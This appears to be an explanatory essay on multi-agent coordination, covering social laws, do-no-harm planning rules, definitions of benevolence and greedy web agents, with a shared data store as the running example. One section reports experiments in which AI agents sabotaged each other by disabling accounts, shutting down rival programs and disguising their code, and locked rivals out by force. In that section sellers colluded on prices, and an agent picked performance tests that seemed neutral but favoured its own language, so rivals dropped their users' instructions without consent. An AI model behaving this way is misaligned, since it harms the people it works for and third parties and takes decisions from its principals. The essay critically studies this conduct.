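| Traffic Law 1 | Nothing | Up to about *n*² | Up to 1,000,000 |
| Traffic Law 2 | Adjacent squares | About *t* + 2*n* | 3,000 |
| Traffic Law 3 | Adjacent squares | About *ct* | 1,500 |
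| Traffic Law 5 | Nothing | At most 4*n* | 4,000 |

Shoham and Tennenholtz infer from the result for Traffic Law 3 that the ability to restart robots easily may be more useful than an elaborate system of communication. The same may be true of the data store, where a short lock would do B little harm if its jobs could pause and resume easily.

### How hard it is to find a law

People devised these traffic laws by hand. Shoham and Tennenholtz also considered having a computer find a useful law from a description of the agents and their focal states, and they proved that this problem is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed law quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists suspect that none exists.

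The problem is hard because prohibitions interact. In the proof, an agent has to pass through a series of states, and each action that moves it forward works only if the law forbids an opposite action, which the agent may need at a later step. The law has to forbid one action in every such pair and still leave a working action at every step. With 20 pairs there are about a million combinations to consider, and with 60 there are more than 10¹⁸.

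Shoham and Tennenholtz showed that limiting how many transitions can change each state makes the problem tractable if there is also a fixed number of focal states and the plans between them are short and follow a predictable sequence of states. If any of these conditions is missing, the problem remains NP-complete. It is also tractable for agents made of a few separate components, such as a robot's location and its arm position, as long as only a few laws affect each component.

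The result is less discouraging because designers have to solve the problem only once, before the agents start. They can also often skip the search, since the value of a rule such as keeping right is clear without simulating every journey.

### Whether the premises hold on an open network

The argument for fixing laws in advance depends on the designers knowing which goals the agents may have, the agents complying, and the law leaving every goal reachable. These assumptions are reasonable for one department's robots, but all three are weaker on an open network, where agents of any design can arrive at any time.

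Designers don't need detailed knowledge of agents' goals when a law works for nearly any goal, as keeping right does for nearly any destination. Whether other laws work depends on what agents want to do. Suppose the data store requires every lock to expire within ten minutes. This law would have freed C's file overnight. It also works better than an instruction to remove locks after use, because the agent sets the expiry time while it is still running. But if a fourth firm joins with an agent that must write to one file for an hour without a break, the law prevents that agent from reaching its goal, which nobody considered when drafting the law.

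Shoham and Tennenholtz acknowledge that the makeup of the agents may be unknown in advance or may change, and ask whether agents could instead converge on a law by trial and error. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998), in *Minimal Social Laws*, suggest choosing a useful law that constrains agents as little as possible, leaving them room to adapt when their goals or abilities change. This is good advice for modest changes, but such a law may still not suit a goal that nobody foresaw.

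Shoham and Tennenholtz thought compliance was among the harder assumptions to relax. Tennenholtz (1998) later wrote that some laws may be irrational to follow if each agent has a different designer. This matters more for some laws than for others. On the four-square grid, an agent that goes anticlockwise while the other goes clockwise causes a crash and loses its own reward, so the law needs little enforcement. Traffic Law 2 is more tempting to break, because a robot that skipped the long wait would probably arrive sooner, while others bore part of the harm.

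An agent that is willing to comply may still fail to, as C did. Fernandez and colleagues describe earlier work on *k*-robustness, which measures whether a system of norms still functions when a certain number of agents do not comply. The traffic laws probably do badly by this measure, since one robot going the wrong way down a street can cause a crash. An expiry rule does better if the store's own software deletes old locks.

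The weakest assumption is that a law leaves every goal reachable. Shoham and Tennenholtz's robots have to visit a square but not stay there, so any number of them can use the same square in turn. But if A's firm needs the only copy of a file to keep its dates day-first and C's firm needs it to keep them month-first, no restriction on the agents' actions can satisfy both firms. A law could specify who gives way, but that would be a choice between their goals rather than a way to prevent interference.

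Interference may also leave a goal reachable but greatly reduce the reward for pursuing it. Fernandez and colleagues call an environment *α*-robust if every agent that plans as though it were alone still receives at least a fraction *α* of the reward it would expect alone. If an agent would expect a reward of *E* alone under a given law, it can count on at least *α* × *E* when the others plan in the same way and obey the law. A speed limit of 10 miles per hour would give self-driving cars a high *α* and a low *E*. With invented numbers, a strict law with *α* = 0.95 and *E* = 10 secures at least 9.5, while a looser one with *α* = 0.7 and *E* = 20 secures at least 14.

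In Fernandez and colleagues' simulations of two agents on small grids, a rule to move slowly helped agents in opposite lanes when fast moves were unreliable. When the agents had to swap corners under a clockwise law, the slow rule helped on short grids but made things worse on longer ones. Without the clockwise law, it reduced performance and added no robustness. A designer therefore can't judge one restriction separately from the others. Even calculating *α* requires a model of every agent's rewards, which separate firms may not want to reveal.

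### Leaving things as they were

An agent can also restrict its own plans without waiting for the others to agree on a law. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) gives the example of a softbot whose user tells it to bring disk use below 90%. It succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files. The user never told it to keep them, because people don't list everything that should stay the same when they ask for one change.

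Weld and Etzioni defined two instructions to fill this gap. If condition *C* was true at the start, *dont-disturb*(*C*) forbids the agent to make it false at any point in its plan. *Restore*(*C*) lets the agent make *C* false while it works but requires *C* to be true again at the end. A dont-disturb rule overrides the user's request, whereas the request overrides a restore rule. The softbot should therefore refuse to free up disk space if that requires deleting valuable files, but it should complete a task even if that requires leaving a file uncompressed.

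Before adding an action to its plan, the agent compares each of the action's effects with each dont-disturb rule. Suppose it is considering whether to delete a paper, under a rule that protects files without a backup. Weld and Etzioni allow four responses to a conflict:

- *Disavow*: the forbidden effect was already true at the start, so the action changes nothing that the rule protects.
- *Confront*: the effect happens only in certain circumstances, and the agent makes sure that they don't arise.
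- *Evade*: the agent does something else that makes the effect harmless, such as backing up the paper.
- *Refuse*: the agent drops the action and looks for another way to reach its goal.

Only a backup or a refusal will work here, since the paper exists and deletion always removes it. Once the agent has a safe plan for the task, it follows the restore rules by adding steps to clean up any changes the plan would leave behind. In the data store, a dont-disturb rule would make B copy the raw table before overwriting it, and a restore rule would make B remove its own lock afterwards.

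Dont-disturb rules only forbid changes from the starting state, so no set of them can contradict itself. Several firms could each add their own rules to B's list, but together the rules might leave B with no legal way to clean the table.

A restore rule doesn't require B to remove C's lock, because the lock was there when B's task began, and a dont-disturb rule that protects other agents' locks would forbid B from removing it. Weld and Etzioni considered a broader rule that would have an agent tidy up after everyone. They saw that the agent would not know what other users were trying to do or when they had finished, and might remove something still in use. B has the same problem, since an old lock may belong to a slow process rather than a dead one.

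Their method also assumes that the agent knows everything relevant about the starting state, knows every effect of its actions, and is the only cause of change. On a shared network the last assumption is false, and an agent that follows a restore rule may interfere with others. Suppose B finds the dates day-first and changes them temporarily for a calculation. Meanwhile, A deliberately rewrites them year-first. If B then restores the day-first format, it undoes A's work. A safer rule would have B reverse only its own changes, and only after checking that nobody else has altered the same data since.

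### Three agents and one codebase

Social laws and restore rules work best when all the agents could succeed if they took enough care. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which the agents could not all succeed. Three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, had to convert a Python program to another language. The program ran on a fourth machine that all three could change. One copy had instructions to use Rust, another Go and the third TypeScript, and none knew about the others at the start. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model and observed the agents over four hours.

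The agents' interference with each other was unintentional at first, but every model quickly interpreted it as deliberate. The agents then retaliated with increasingly aggressive sabotage, which included disabling accounts, shutting down rival programs and disguising their own code.

Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups: one agent locked the others out by force, all but one agent gave up, the agents agreed on a truce, or the conflict was not settled. Most episodes with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or without a settlement. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of the episodes (about 118 out of 120) ended in a truce.

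That figure, which later commentary repeats, comes from Anthropic and describes only how the episodes ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, an agent first won by force, then reversed the lockout and joined a truce. Anthropic counts those runs as truces and doesn't say how many there were, but it reports that Mythos-class models "often" locked other agents out before finding a productive resolution. A high rate of truces is therefore compatible with a lot of damage before the truce, and a more capable model may resort to force sooner. Anthropic doesn't publish exact shares for the other models, so the size of the difference between generations is unclear, though its direction is clear.

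*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, an independent commentary, notes that every agent was a Claude model, that the researchers created the conflict and gave the agents full administrative rights, and that no formal paper or code accompanies the results. Anthropic writes that behaviour in a real deployment inspired the experiment, but does not describe it. The results are good evidence of how such a conflict can unfold, but almost no evidence of how often one occurs.

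In another of the study's experiments, groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game in a shared repository. In groups of 80, agents on Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes and those on Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but the changes often conflicted and the agents abandoned most of them. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had far more of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent avoided interference by staying in its own files. Only agents on Sonnet 5 edited the same files and still had a high rate of accepted changes. All the games were bad, and appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

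Agents find it harder to avoid interfering with each other when they make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their code branches the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents adopted the same strategy and all defected at once. Agents sharing a job queue similarly overloaded it with requests.

Interference was less of a problem in a search for security flaws, where one agent's mistake did not spoil another's work. A group of 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 flaws in 15 open-source projects, using 27 million tokens. Agents working separately found 21 flaws, using 6.5 million tokens. About half of the group's flaws were outside the directories that the separate agents had to search, and within those directories the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw. The two methods found only 12 flaws in common,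 so using both seems more useful than choosing one.

Anthropic also tested how well agents use what others tell them. In groups of four, with the decisive facts split among the members, Mythos 5 chose the best option about 85% of the time and the other models 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. In another test, one of four informants lied at a fixed rate, and newer models were better at working out whom to ignore. A blocked agent needs the same skill to judge whether to believe a rival that claims the damage was an accident.

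### Whom a truce serves

In many of the successful truces, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code, wrote down what the conflict was about and asked a human to intervene. The users could then decide which language they wanted. In several Mythos 5 episodes, however, the agents decided for themselves by running performance tests on each language version, with the winner to take over the codebase. The agent told to use Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents abandoned what their users had asked for.

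The agents cooperated by agreeing on a procedure, keeping to it and stopping the damage. This benefited the user who wanted Rust and anyone who depended on the program. The other two users didn't get the language they had asked for and had no say in the decision. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* concludes that the delegation failed even though the truce succeeded.

This is mostly right, although at most one instruction could have prevailed, so at least two users were going to be disappointed anyway. An endless fight would probably have been worse for them than losing a contest. But the truce took away their chance to choose how to settle the dispute. A lawyer who thinks a settlement is wise still needs the client's consent, and an agent should need its user's consent too. One of these users might have accepted a contest on speed, while another might have cared more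 about how easily their staff could maintain the code, which a speed test doesn't measure.

Agents can also cooperate at the expense of people outside the group. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents played competing sellers with identical costs. With a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny. Each seller's principal would profit, and the buyers would pay for it. In the Rust contest, two of the agents bargained away their own principals' instructions.

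After several incidents, including the July attack on Hugging Face, Anderson wrote in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that developers want an agent to stay with its assigned goal when a group of other agents is pursuing something else, but that an agent too attached to its goal may take extreme action against anyone in its way. Training against either failure could therefore make the other worse.

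The tension is smaller if an agent treats pausing and conceding as separate decisions. An agent in conflict with another over a file can stop, undo its own damage and report the conflict, and it can still pursue its principal's goal afterwards. The delay could be a serious problem for A, which has a report due by the end of the day. But the principal should decide whether to give up the goal. If A and C have opposite instructions about the dates, their agents might also find that two copies of the table, one in each format, would satisfy both firms. They could make the copies without asking anyone, provided that the store has room and neither firm needs a single version.

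## What makes help benevolent

Agent B could delete C's abandoned lock as a kindness. Suppose that B has confirmed C's process is dead, that the store's rules let any agent delete a dead lock, and that deleting this one would take B a minute. B is busy with a job that doesn't involve the locked file, and nobody has asked for help. Most people would call deleting the lock benevolent. Researchers on multi-agent systems have used that word in at least four ways, and only some of them fit B.

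### Shared goals and obedience

In 1985, Rosenschein and Genesereth dropped the premise that agents have identical or non-conflicting goals, which they called the "benevolent agent assumption". Benevolence in this sense depends on what a group of agents want, not on what any of them does. B is not benevolent, because its firm and A's firm have competing uses for B's computing time, and deleting the lock wouldn't change that. If one firm owned all three agents and gave them a common goal, B would be benevolent even while it ignored the lock. Mohamed and Huhns report a complaint by Durfee, Lesser and Corkill that these benevolent agents are really selfish, because they act only to achieve their own interpretation of the goals. The complaint seems fair, since wanting to win the match is enough to explain why a footballer passes to a better-placed teammate.

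Agents that share a goal can still come into conflict. Rosenschein and Genesereth give the example of robots building a space station. All of them want the station finished, but they may have minor conflicts when fuel runs low or objects drift away, and they could settle these by negotiating.

Other researchers call an agent benevolent if it accepts every request. According to Mohamed and Huhns, Jennings and Wooldridge define a benevolent agent as one that helps whenever another agent asks, while Jennings and Campos describe agents that perform every goal they can, first come, first served. This definition has a common origin with the one based on shared goals, although Mohamed and Huhns treat the two as competing. Rosenschein and Genesereth's description of the assumption of benevolence includes agents carrying out the tasks that others request.

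When all the agents have one owner, an agent can be benevolent by accepting every request, because a request from another agent will probably serve the goal they share. When there are several owners, an agent that does this is better described as obedient. It will delete C's dead lock if A asks, but it will also delete A's table if a competitor asks.

### Taking on another agent's goal

The Italian cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi starts from the helper's reasons. Castelfranchi (2013), in *Cognitivizing “Norms”. Norm Internalization and Processing*, defines goal adoption as coming to have a goal just because one believes that another agent has it. For agents *x* and *y* and a goal *p*, his formula is roughly

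Goal-adopt(*x*, *y*, *p*) = R-Goal(*x*, *p*, Bel(*x*, Goal(*y*, *p*))).

The right-hand side means that *x* has the goal *p* because, and for as long as, *x* believes *y* has it. If B adopts A's goal of opening the file and then learns that A no longer needs it, B drops the goal too.

Castelfranchi points out that the formula might also cover imitation. If B sees A trying to reserve a fast processor and then wants one too, B is following A's example without helping A. He suggests a stricter version in which *x* wants *y* to *obtain* *p*, meaning that *p* comes true and *y* believes it has. Under this version, B should send A a message when it deletes the lock, because A may otherwise keep waiting for a file that is already open.

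Agents adopt goals for different reasons, and Castelfranchi distinguishes three kinds of adoption:

- *Terminal*, or altruistic: the helper has no further advantage in view. B deletes the lock because A wants the file open, and for no other reason. Castelfranchi considers this rare.
- *Instrumental*: the helper adopts the goal as part of a plan for its own benefit. Castelfranchi quotes Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's and baker's self-interest. B would be in the baker's position if it cleaned A's table for a fee.
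- *Cooperative*: the agents need each other to achieve one and the same goal. B would clean the table for this reason if its firm and A's had jointly promised the delivery report.

Instrumental and cooperative helpers have different reasons to be honest. A paid cleaner may gain by taking the fee and doing careless work, but a partner on a joint report who worked carelessly would spoil its own result. When Rosenschein and Genesereth's benevolent agents share a goal, they help for cooperative reasons, so Castelfranchi would not call them altruistic.

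Whether help is benevolent is separate from whether anyone asked for it. Castelfranchi calls it *adhesion* when the helper adopts a goal partly because the other agent wants it to. Other help can be spontaneous, and can even go against the other agent's wishes. According to Mohamed and Huhns, his 1995 book with Rosaria Conte defined benevolence more strictly, requiring an agent to adopt other agents' goals without their asking for or even expecting it. This seems too strict, since someone who gives directions to a lost stranger is no less kind because the stranger asked.

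### Four conditions

Mohamed and Huhns thought that definitions based only on an individual agent's costs and benefits left out the older idea of goodwill. They call an agent benevolent if it meets four conditions:

1. It helps other agents voluntarily, without a command to do so.
2. It intends its help to benefit the society to which it belongs.
3. It expects no immediate reward.
4. It helps while pursuing a goal of its own, and the help neither prevents it from reaching that goal nor brings it closer.

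The first condition is slightly unclear. Mohamed and Huhns later write that benevolent agents act without any request, but one of their examples is a search agent that shares its results when another agent asks for them. The definition is more consistent if it excludes commands but allows requests, since B can refuse a request.

The fourth condition excludes help that the helper needs for itself. In an earlier report, *Benevolent Agents*, Mohamed and Huhns (1998) simulated agents carrying boxes to a target that none could reach until they had moved other boxes out of the way. Mohamed and Huhns acknowledged that clearing the way did not fit their idea of benevolence, because the agents had to do it and benefited immediately.

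The table applies four definitions to variations on the case. "Unasked" stands for Conte and Castelfranchi's definition as Mohamed and Huhns report it.

| What B does | Shared goals | Accepts every request | Unasked, no advantage in view | Four conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletes the lock unasked, for nothing | No | Can't tell | Yes | Yes |
| Deletes it for nothing because A asks | No | Only if B would accept any request | No | Yes |
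| Deletes it because B needs the file now | No | Can't tell | No | No |
| Deletes it only because A's firm pays at once | No | No | No | No |

The "yes" verdicts under the four conditions assume that B means to help the store's users in general. If B deletes the lock only because it will need the file tomorrow, it still meets three of the conditions: nobody commanded it, the reward is not immediate, and its current job is unaffected. It fails only the condition about intention, which the other agents can't observe. They can see only that the lock is gone and that nobody has asked for payment.

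A definition that depends on motives is therefore hard for agents to apply to each other. It is more useful to a designer, who can decide what an agent weighs before it helps. For example, the designer could have B delete a dead lock whenever B has time to spare, whether or not B will ever need the file.

### Whether a benevolent agent is autonomous

Several researchers have argued that benevolent agents cannot be autonomous. Mohamed and Huhns quote a version by d'Inverno, Luck and Wooldridge, which comes to this:

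1. A benevolent agent always tries to do what other agents request.
2. An autonomous agent decides for itself which goals to take on.
3. An agent that always tries to do what others request leaves that decision to them.
4. Therefore, a benevolent agent is not autonomous.

Mohamed and Huhns reject the first premise and conclude that the criticism is invalid. Their benevolent agents choose whether to help, and society does not punish them for declining. A fairer conclusion is that the criticism succeeds against agents that accept every request but does not apply to agents that meet the four conditions. Both sides could accept this, since they use "benevolent" to describe different agents.

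Mohamed and Huhns quote Castelfranchi's objection to "universally and genetically benevolent agents", which help everyone because they were made that way. The fact that nobody requested the help does not answer this objection, because an agent can act unasked without ever deciding whether to help. B does this if its designer programs it to delete every dead lock.

Castelfranchi's own account of autonomy offers a better reply. In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (Castelfranchi, 1995), he argues that autonomy is relational and distinguishes executive from motivational autonomy. In later slides (Castelfranchi, 2011), he explains that an agent is autonomous from a particular agent, in a particular context and for a particular goal. The fullest form is motivational autonomy, which means having one's own goals, not just freedom in how to pursue someone else's.

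B can therefore be autonomous from A and C even if it isn't autonomous from its designer. On a shared network, this kind of autonomy probably matters most, because it prevents A from controlling how B spends its time just by sending requests. If autonomy also required independence from the designer, selfish agents would be no more autonomous than benevolent ones, because an agent built to maximise its firm's profit did not choose that goal either.

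A stronger form of the objection is that an autonomous agent must be selfish, a view Mohamed and Huhns attribute to d'Inverno and Luck. *Bounded autonomy* (2007), a summary of some of Conte and Castelfranchi's ideas, includes the premise that an autonomous agent generates new goals as means to goals it already has. This might support the view, since B would then adopt A's goal only if doing so served a goal B already had.

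But B may already have a standing goal that isn't for its own benefit, such as keeping the store usable for everyone. Deleting the lock serves that goal, so it satisfies the premise even if B gets nothing else from it. The argument that autonomy requires selfishness depends on confusing "a goal of its own" with "a goal about its own advantage".

*Bounded autonomy* also describes how one agent can influence another to adopt a goal that is not in the second agent's interest. So an agent can adopt a goal unselfishly without having made much of a choice. An agent's ability to assess and refuse a request is better evidence of its autonomy than whether its help was selfish.

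*On being responsible* (David, Sichman and Coelho, 1999) shows how a designer can encourage help and still leave the agent this choice. Its principles are permissions: an agent may adopt another agent's goal if it knows that one of its own actions would achieve that goal, and it may take an action if it knows that another agent wants it to. A responsible agent should follow as many principles as its resources allow. The scheme is preliminary and assumes that any effect agents have on each other's goals is positive. It would permit B to open a file for A, but it has no principle yet for a case where a fourth agent needs the file to stay closed.

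### Whether helping is rational

The other main objection is about the cost of helping. Mohamed and Huhns attribute it to Castelfranchi, Miceli and Conte, and it can be set out as follows:

1. A rational agent uses its resources only where it expects some benefit to itself.
2. A benevolent agent uses resources to help others without any benefit to itself.
3. Therefore, a benevolent agent is not rational.

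Mohamed and Huhns say that a benevolent agent helps only when it can still reach its own goal. In their example, a mattress in the road forces every car to slow down and go around it. A driver exploring the town will stop and move the mattress, but a driver taking a heart attack patient to hospital will not.

This reply depends on the agent's goal. If B's job is due at six and will be done by five, B can spend a minute deleting the lock and still finish on time. If B's goal is to finish as early as possible, every lock it deletes delays it.

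David and colleagues describe two ideas of rationality that explain the difference. In Allen Newell's version, an agent selects an action if it knows that the action will lead to one of its goals. In the version from economics, an agent maximises its expected utility, a numerical measure of how good an outcome is for it. B meets its deadline whether or not it deletes the lock, so it has no reason to object under Newell's principle. An agent that maximises utility would need something in return for the minute, unless its utility also counts the benefit to others. Mohamed and Huhns have therefore weakened the objection's first premise without refuting it. Newell's weaker version of rationality may be good enough for agents whose goals are deadlines.

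Under Jennings and Campos's principle of social rationality, an agent may perform an action if the joint benefit to itself and its society is greater than the joint loss. If deleting the lock takes B one minute and saves A and C 30 minutes each, the net joint gain is 59 minutes, so B may delete it.

David and colleagues object that calculating utility takes a lot of computation and that agents of different designs may not be maximising it. They argue that other agents' goals are easier to recognise. This is true of the lock, since B can tell that A wants the file open without knowing what an open file is worth to A. But knowing the goal isn't always enough. If removing the lock took B an hour and saved A one minute, B would need to compare, at least roughly, the time lost and saved to see that the help was a bad idea.

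### Whether helping pays in the long run

Mohamed and Huhns also argue that helping eventually benefits the helper, because if the society is doing well, all its members must be too.

Help can benefit the group and still leave the helper worse off. Suppose B spends 10 minutes on a repair that saves three other agents 5 minutes each. The group gains 5 minutes overall, but B loses 10. B comes out ahead only if the repair leads to more than 10 minutes of help that it would not otherwise have received. An agent that never repairs anything uses the same well-kept store without losing the 10 minutes.

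In their 1998 report, Mohamed and Huhns wrote that benevolent action helps the helper only if other agents also act benevolently. B's help must also change how the others behave. If they will help regardless of what B does, B does best by leaving the work to them, just as each user in the TCP game does best with the defective version. Mohamed and Huhns suggest that B's help may encourage the others to act benevolently, and cite Susan Blackmore's idea that altruism spreads altruism. Agents might also help only those that have helped them, which the next section examines.

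A helper can expect no immediate reward and still benefit from helping in the long run. If B deletes the lock in order to be rewarded next month, the reward explains why its decision is rational, but the help is instrumental in Castelfranchi's sense, because his definition of terminal adoption excludes any calculated personal advantage, however delayed. If the reward is only a side effect, the help can be terminal, but then the reward isn't B's reason for helping and can't explain why its decision was rational.

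Benevolent help can easily become greedy help, as one of Mohamed and Huhns's proposals shows. They imagine search agents contributing their results to a shared database, and consider this benevolent because contributors have no guarantee of getting anything back. They then suggest that agents that contribute more might get higher priority when using the database. Once agents know about that rule, selfish ones also have a reason to contribute.

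Separating the designer's reasons from the agent's makes the two claims easier to combine. B's designer may build B to delete dead locks without calculating any return, because the designer believes that a store full of helpful agents will serve the firm better over the years. B's own rule refers only to what others need. The design is worthwhile for the firm only if the designer's belief is true, and a claim about the whole society's welfare doesn't establish that.

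### Whose resources the helper gives away

B's minute belongs to B's firm, which pays for the computing time, although the discussion so far has treated it as B's own. Unlike a person who gives away an afternoon, an agent that gives away its time does so at its principal's expense.

Rosenschein and Genesereth mention an automated secretary that arranges a schedule with another secretary "while properly representing the desires of its owner". If the secretary gave up its owner's best hours whenever someone asked, it would be generous with its owner's time. Mohamed and Huhns recognise part of this problem. They expect agents to act as surrogates and take on their owners' characteristics, including benevolence. They also say that an agent seeking the best deal on a contract will not help its competitors.

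Their fourth condition, however, protects the agent's goal but not the principal's budget. Suppose B deletes 300 dead locks a month, spending a minute on each, and never misses a deadline. That takes 5 hours of computing, or $50 if an hour is worth $10 to the firm. The firm may be happy to spend it, but B can't infer that from finishing its own jobs on time.

An agent can give away information as well as time. When Mohamed and Huhns's search agent shares its results, it may also reveal what its owner was searching for. A competitor could learn that B's firm has been looking up warehouse prices in a new city. The firm might mind this far more than the time spent on the search.

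The simplest solution is for the principal to authorise some help in advance. B's firm could allow B up to ten minutes a day to delete dead locks and forbid it to share any of the firm's data. This makes the first of the four conditions ambiguous, because B would be following its principal's instructions. The condition works better if it covers only commands from the other agents. B's help is then voluntary in relation to A and C, and its firm is the benevolent party in the ordinary sense, because the firm chose to give up B's time.

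### Moving boxes

Mohamed and Huhns tested benevolence in two simulations. The simulation in their 1998 report used a 15-by-15 grid, where agents had to find boxes and carry them to a target. When a box blocked its path, a benevolent agent moved the box aside to help the agents behind it, while a non-benevolent agent stepped to a random free square. The table gives averages over three runs for each layout in which help was optional.

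| Layout | Moves without benevolence | Moves with benevolence | Boxes moved aside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Many boxes near the target | 577 | 435 | 13 |
| 3 agents, 21 boxes | 219 | 245 | 6 |
| 21 agents, 3 boxes | 142 | 140 | 0 |

In the first layout, benevolence saved 142 moves but required picking up and putting down about 13 extra boxes. With 3 agents and 21 boxes, the benevolent agents made 26 more moves on average and also handled more boxes. Mohamed and Huhns write only that the differences were not large. There were three runs, which varied widely, so the differences may well be due to chance. With 21 agents and 3 boxes, no agent moved a box aside, so there was no benevolence to measure.

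The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the non-benevolent agents. An agent that steps at random may wander away from the target, so some of the 142 moves may be due to poor navigation. A better test would have compared moving the box aside with taking the shortest way around it. The agents also shared a goal, since they were all clearing the same set of boxes, so the results don't apply directly to agents with different principals.

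### The mattress in the road

The later simulation is based on the mattress example. Cars travel along a road 32 units long. A new car enters every four cycles on average, and by default the program picks a random place to drop a mattress once every ten cycles. A non-benevolent car loses 5 cycles going around a mattress. A benevolent car loses 10 cycles removing it, but later cars lose no time there. Each car has a time limit between 32 and 96 cycles. A benevolent car stops removing mattresses once it has no more time left than it needs to finish the road.

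Each run lasted 2,000 cycles, and Mohamed and Huhns measured how long cars took on average to complete the road. At every level of traffic, cars finished sooner when all of them were benevolent than when none were, though the difference was small when traffic was very heavy. When Mohamed and Huhns varied the frequency of mattresses, the benevolent cars were faster up to a probability of 40% per cycle. Above that, there was no significant difference.

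The group's benefit from removing a mattress depends on how many cars come later. If a car removes the mattress, the total delay is 10 cycles. If it goes around, and *n* later cars do the same, the total delay is 5 + 5*n*. Removing the mattress therefore breaks even for the group when *n* = 1 and saves 5 cycles when *n* = 2. The car that removes it is 5 cycles worse off than if it had gone around, however many cars benefit.

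If removing an obstacle takes time *r* and avoiding it takes time *a*, the group recovers the extra time spent on removal once (*r* − *a*)/*a* later agents benefit. Suppose B needs 12 minutes to make sure that C's process is dead and delete the lock, but only 2 minutes to save to a different file. B's help then has to spare five later agents the 2-minute workaround to make up for the 10 extra minutes B spent.

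Mohamed and Huhns give two reasons why the advantage disappears when mattresses are frequent. One is that a new mattress soon replaces the old one, so each removal benefits perhaps one other car, which is the break-even point. The other is that benevolent cars run out of spare time and start going around mattresses like everyone else. The shortage of time is probably more important. The program drops at most one mattress per cycle at a random place, so even at the highest frequency, a cleared place on a 32-unit road should stay clear for about 32 cycles or more on average, long enough for several cars to pass. But cars start with an average of 32 cycles to spare, and three removals use nearly all of them.

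When Mohamed and Huhns also mixed the two types of car, average times improved sharply once more than 20% were benevolent, and hardly changed beyond 50%. A simple calculation shows why. If a share *h* of the cars is benevolent, an average of (1 − *h*)/*h* other cars will go around a mattress before a benevolent one arrives. This assumes that benevolent cars always have time to stop and that cars don't hold each other up.

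| Share of benevolent cars | Cars that go around first | Total delay per mattress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9 | 55 cycles |
| 20% | 4 | 30 cycles |
| 50% | 1 | 15 cycles |
| 100% | 0 | 10 cycles |

Going from 20% to 50% saves 15 cycles per mattress, while going from 50% to 100% saves only 5. The calculation does not explain the sharp improvement above 20%, because it predicts the largest gains below that level. Queues of cars or chance might account for the difference. Mohamed and Huhns give no margins of error and describe these runs as preliminary to a fuller statistical study.

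### Whether the helpers lose

Mohamed and Huhns report one average for all the cars on the mixed roads, not separate averages for benevolent and non-benevolent cars, so their results don't show whether the helpers lose by helping. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average is 120 cycles on a road without helpers and 80 when half the cars help. The helpers might take 85 cycles and the others 75. The helpers would then be better off than on a road where nobody helped, but worse off than the cars that didn't help.

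This pattern is likely, because both types use the same road and helpers lose more time at each mattress they remove. It is not certain, because a car stuck behind a helper may share its delay, and a helper that runs out of time behaves like any other car. Separate averages for the two types would show whether the pattern holds.

The simulation also tracked the percentage of cars that finished late, which would have tested the claim that benevolent agents don't sacrifice their own goals, but Mohamed and Huhns do not report this percentage for their experiments. Under the stopping rule as they describe it, a car with two cycles to spare could still begin a ten-cycle removal and finish late.

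The simulation also can't test whether helping is worthwhile in the long run. Each car travels the road once and never meets the others again, so it can't return a favour, and cars don't learn from each other's example. Removing a mattress always takes the same time and never does harm, whereas B might delete a lock that a slow process still needs.

Mohamed and Huhns conclude that a society needs only about half its members to be benevolent. If a single designer built all the cars, that designer could have half of them remove mattresses from the road and accept the disadvantage to those cars. If there were many designers, each would prefer that other designers' cars remove the mattresses.

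## Greedy conduct and help given for return

A designer who would rather leave helping to other designers' agents might go further and build a greedy agent. Agents can be greedy in two ways. *Greedy use* means taking more of a shared resource than the task needs, as agent A would do by sending the same request to every machine in the store and keeping whichever answer arrives first. *Greedy help* means helping only for an immediate gain, as agent B would do if it cleaned A's table only when A paid a fee that day.

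Demanding a return for help and flooding the store with requests need not go together. B might ask for something in return for every favour and still send its own requests one at a time. B doesn't interfere with A by refusing to work for nothing, but if A floods the store, it slows down even firms that have never dealt with A.

### How many sites to ask

Bicchieri, Pollack and Rovelli (1996) studied greedy use in *The Potential for Cooperation among Web Agents* through what they called the multiple-access problem. An agent wants a piece of information, knows several sites that have it, and must decide how many queries to send and when. A person looking for a weather forecast usually tries one site and moves on if it is slow. A program can easily query a dozen sites at once, and if queries are free, it seems to have no reason to limit them.

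With two agents and two sites, greedy conduct leaves neither agent worse off. Each agent wants to be first at one site or more, and can query either one site at random or both. Querying both is the dominant strategy. When both agents do this, each is first somewhere three times out of four, as often as when each queries one site at random.

Adding a third agent changes the result. Suppose an agent gets 12 if it is first at any site, 6 if its best place is second, and 0 if it is third at every site it queries. When all three query one site, an agent comes first with probability 7/12, second with probability 1/3 and third with probability 1/12, so its expected payoff is 7 + 2 + 0 = 9. The table gives an agent's expected payoff in each case.

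| What the other two agents do | Agent queries one site | Agent queries both sites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both query one | 9 | 11.25 |
| One queries one, the other queries both | 7.5 | 10 |
| Both query both | 6 | 8.67 |

Querying both sites is better in every row, so all three agents do it and get 8.67 each, when they could have had 9 by querying only one. This is a mild prisoner's dilemma. Bicchieri and colleagues write that the agents would do "much better" with one query each, but by their formulas the gain is only 1/36 of the difference between the best and worst payoffs. They add that the gain grows as more agents compete for the same sites. The payoffs depend only on the order of arrival and leave out the delay at a crowded site, which is probably the greater harm.

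A fee above 2.67 per query would make a single query the dominant strategy, because the second query is worth between 2.25 and 2.67 to an agent, depending on what the others do.

Agents also have choices between one query and a flood. Bicchieri and colleagues list five strategies:

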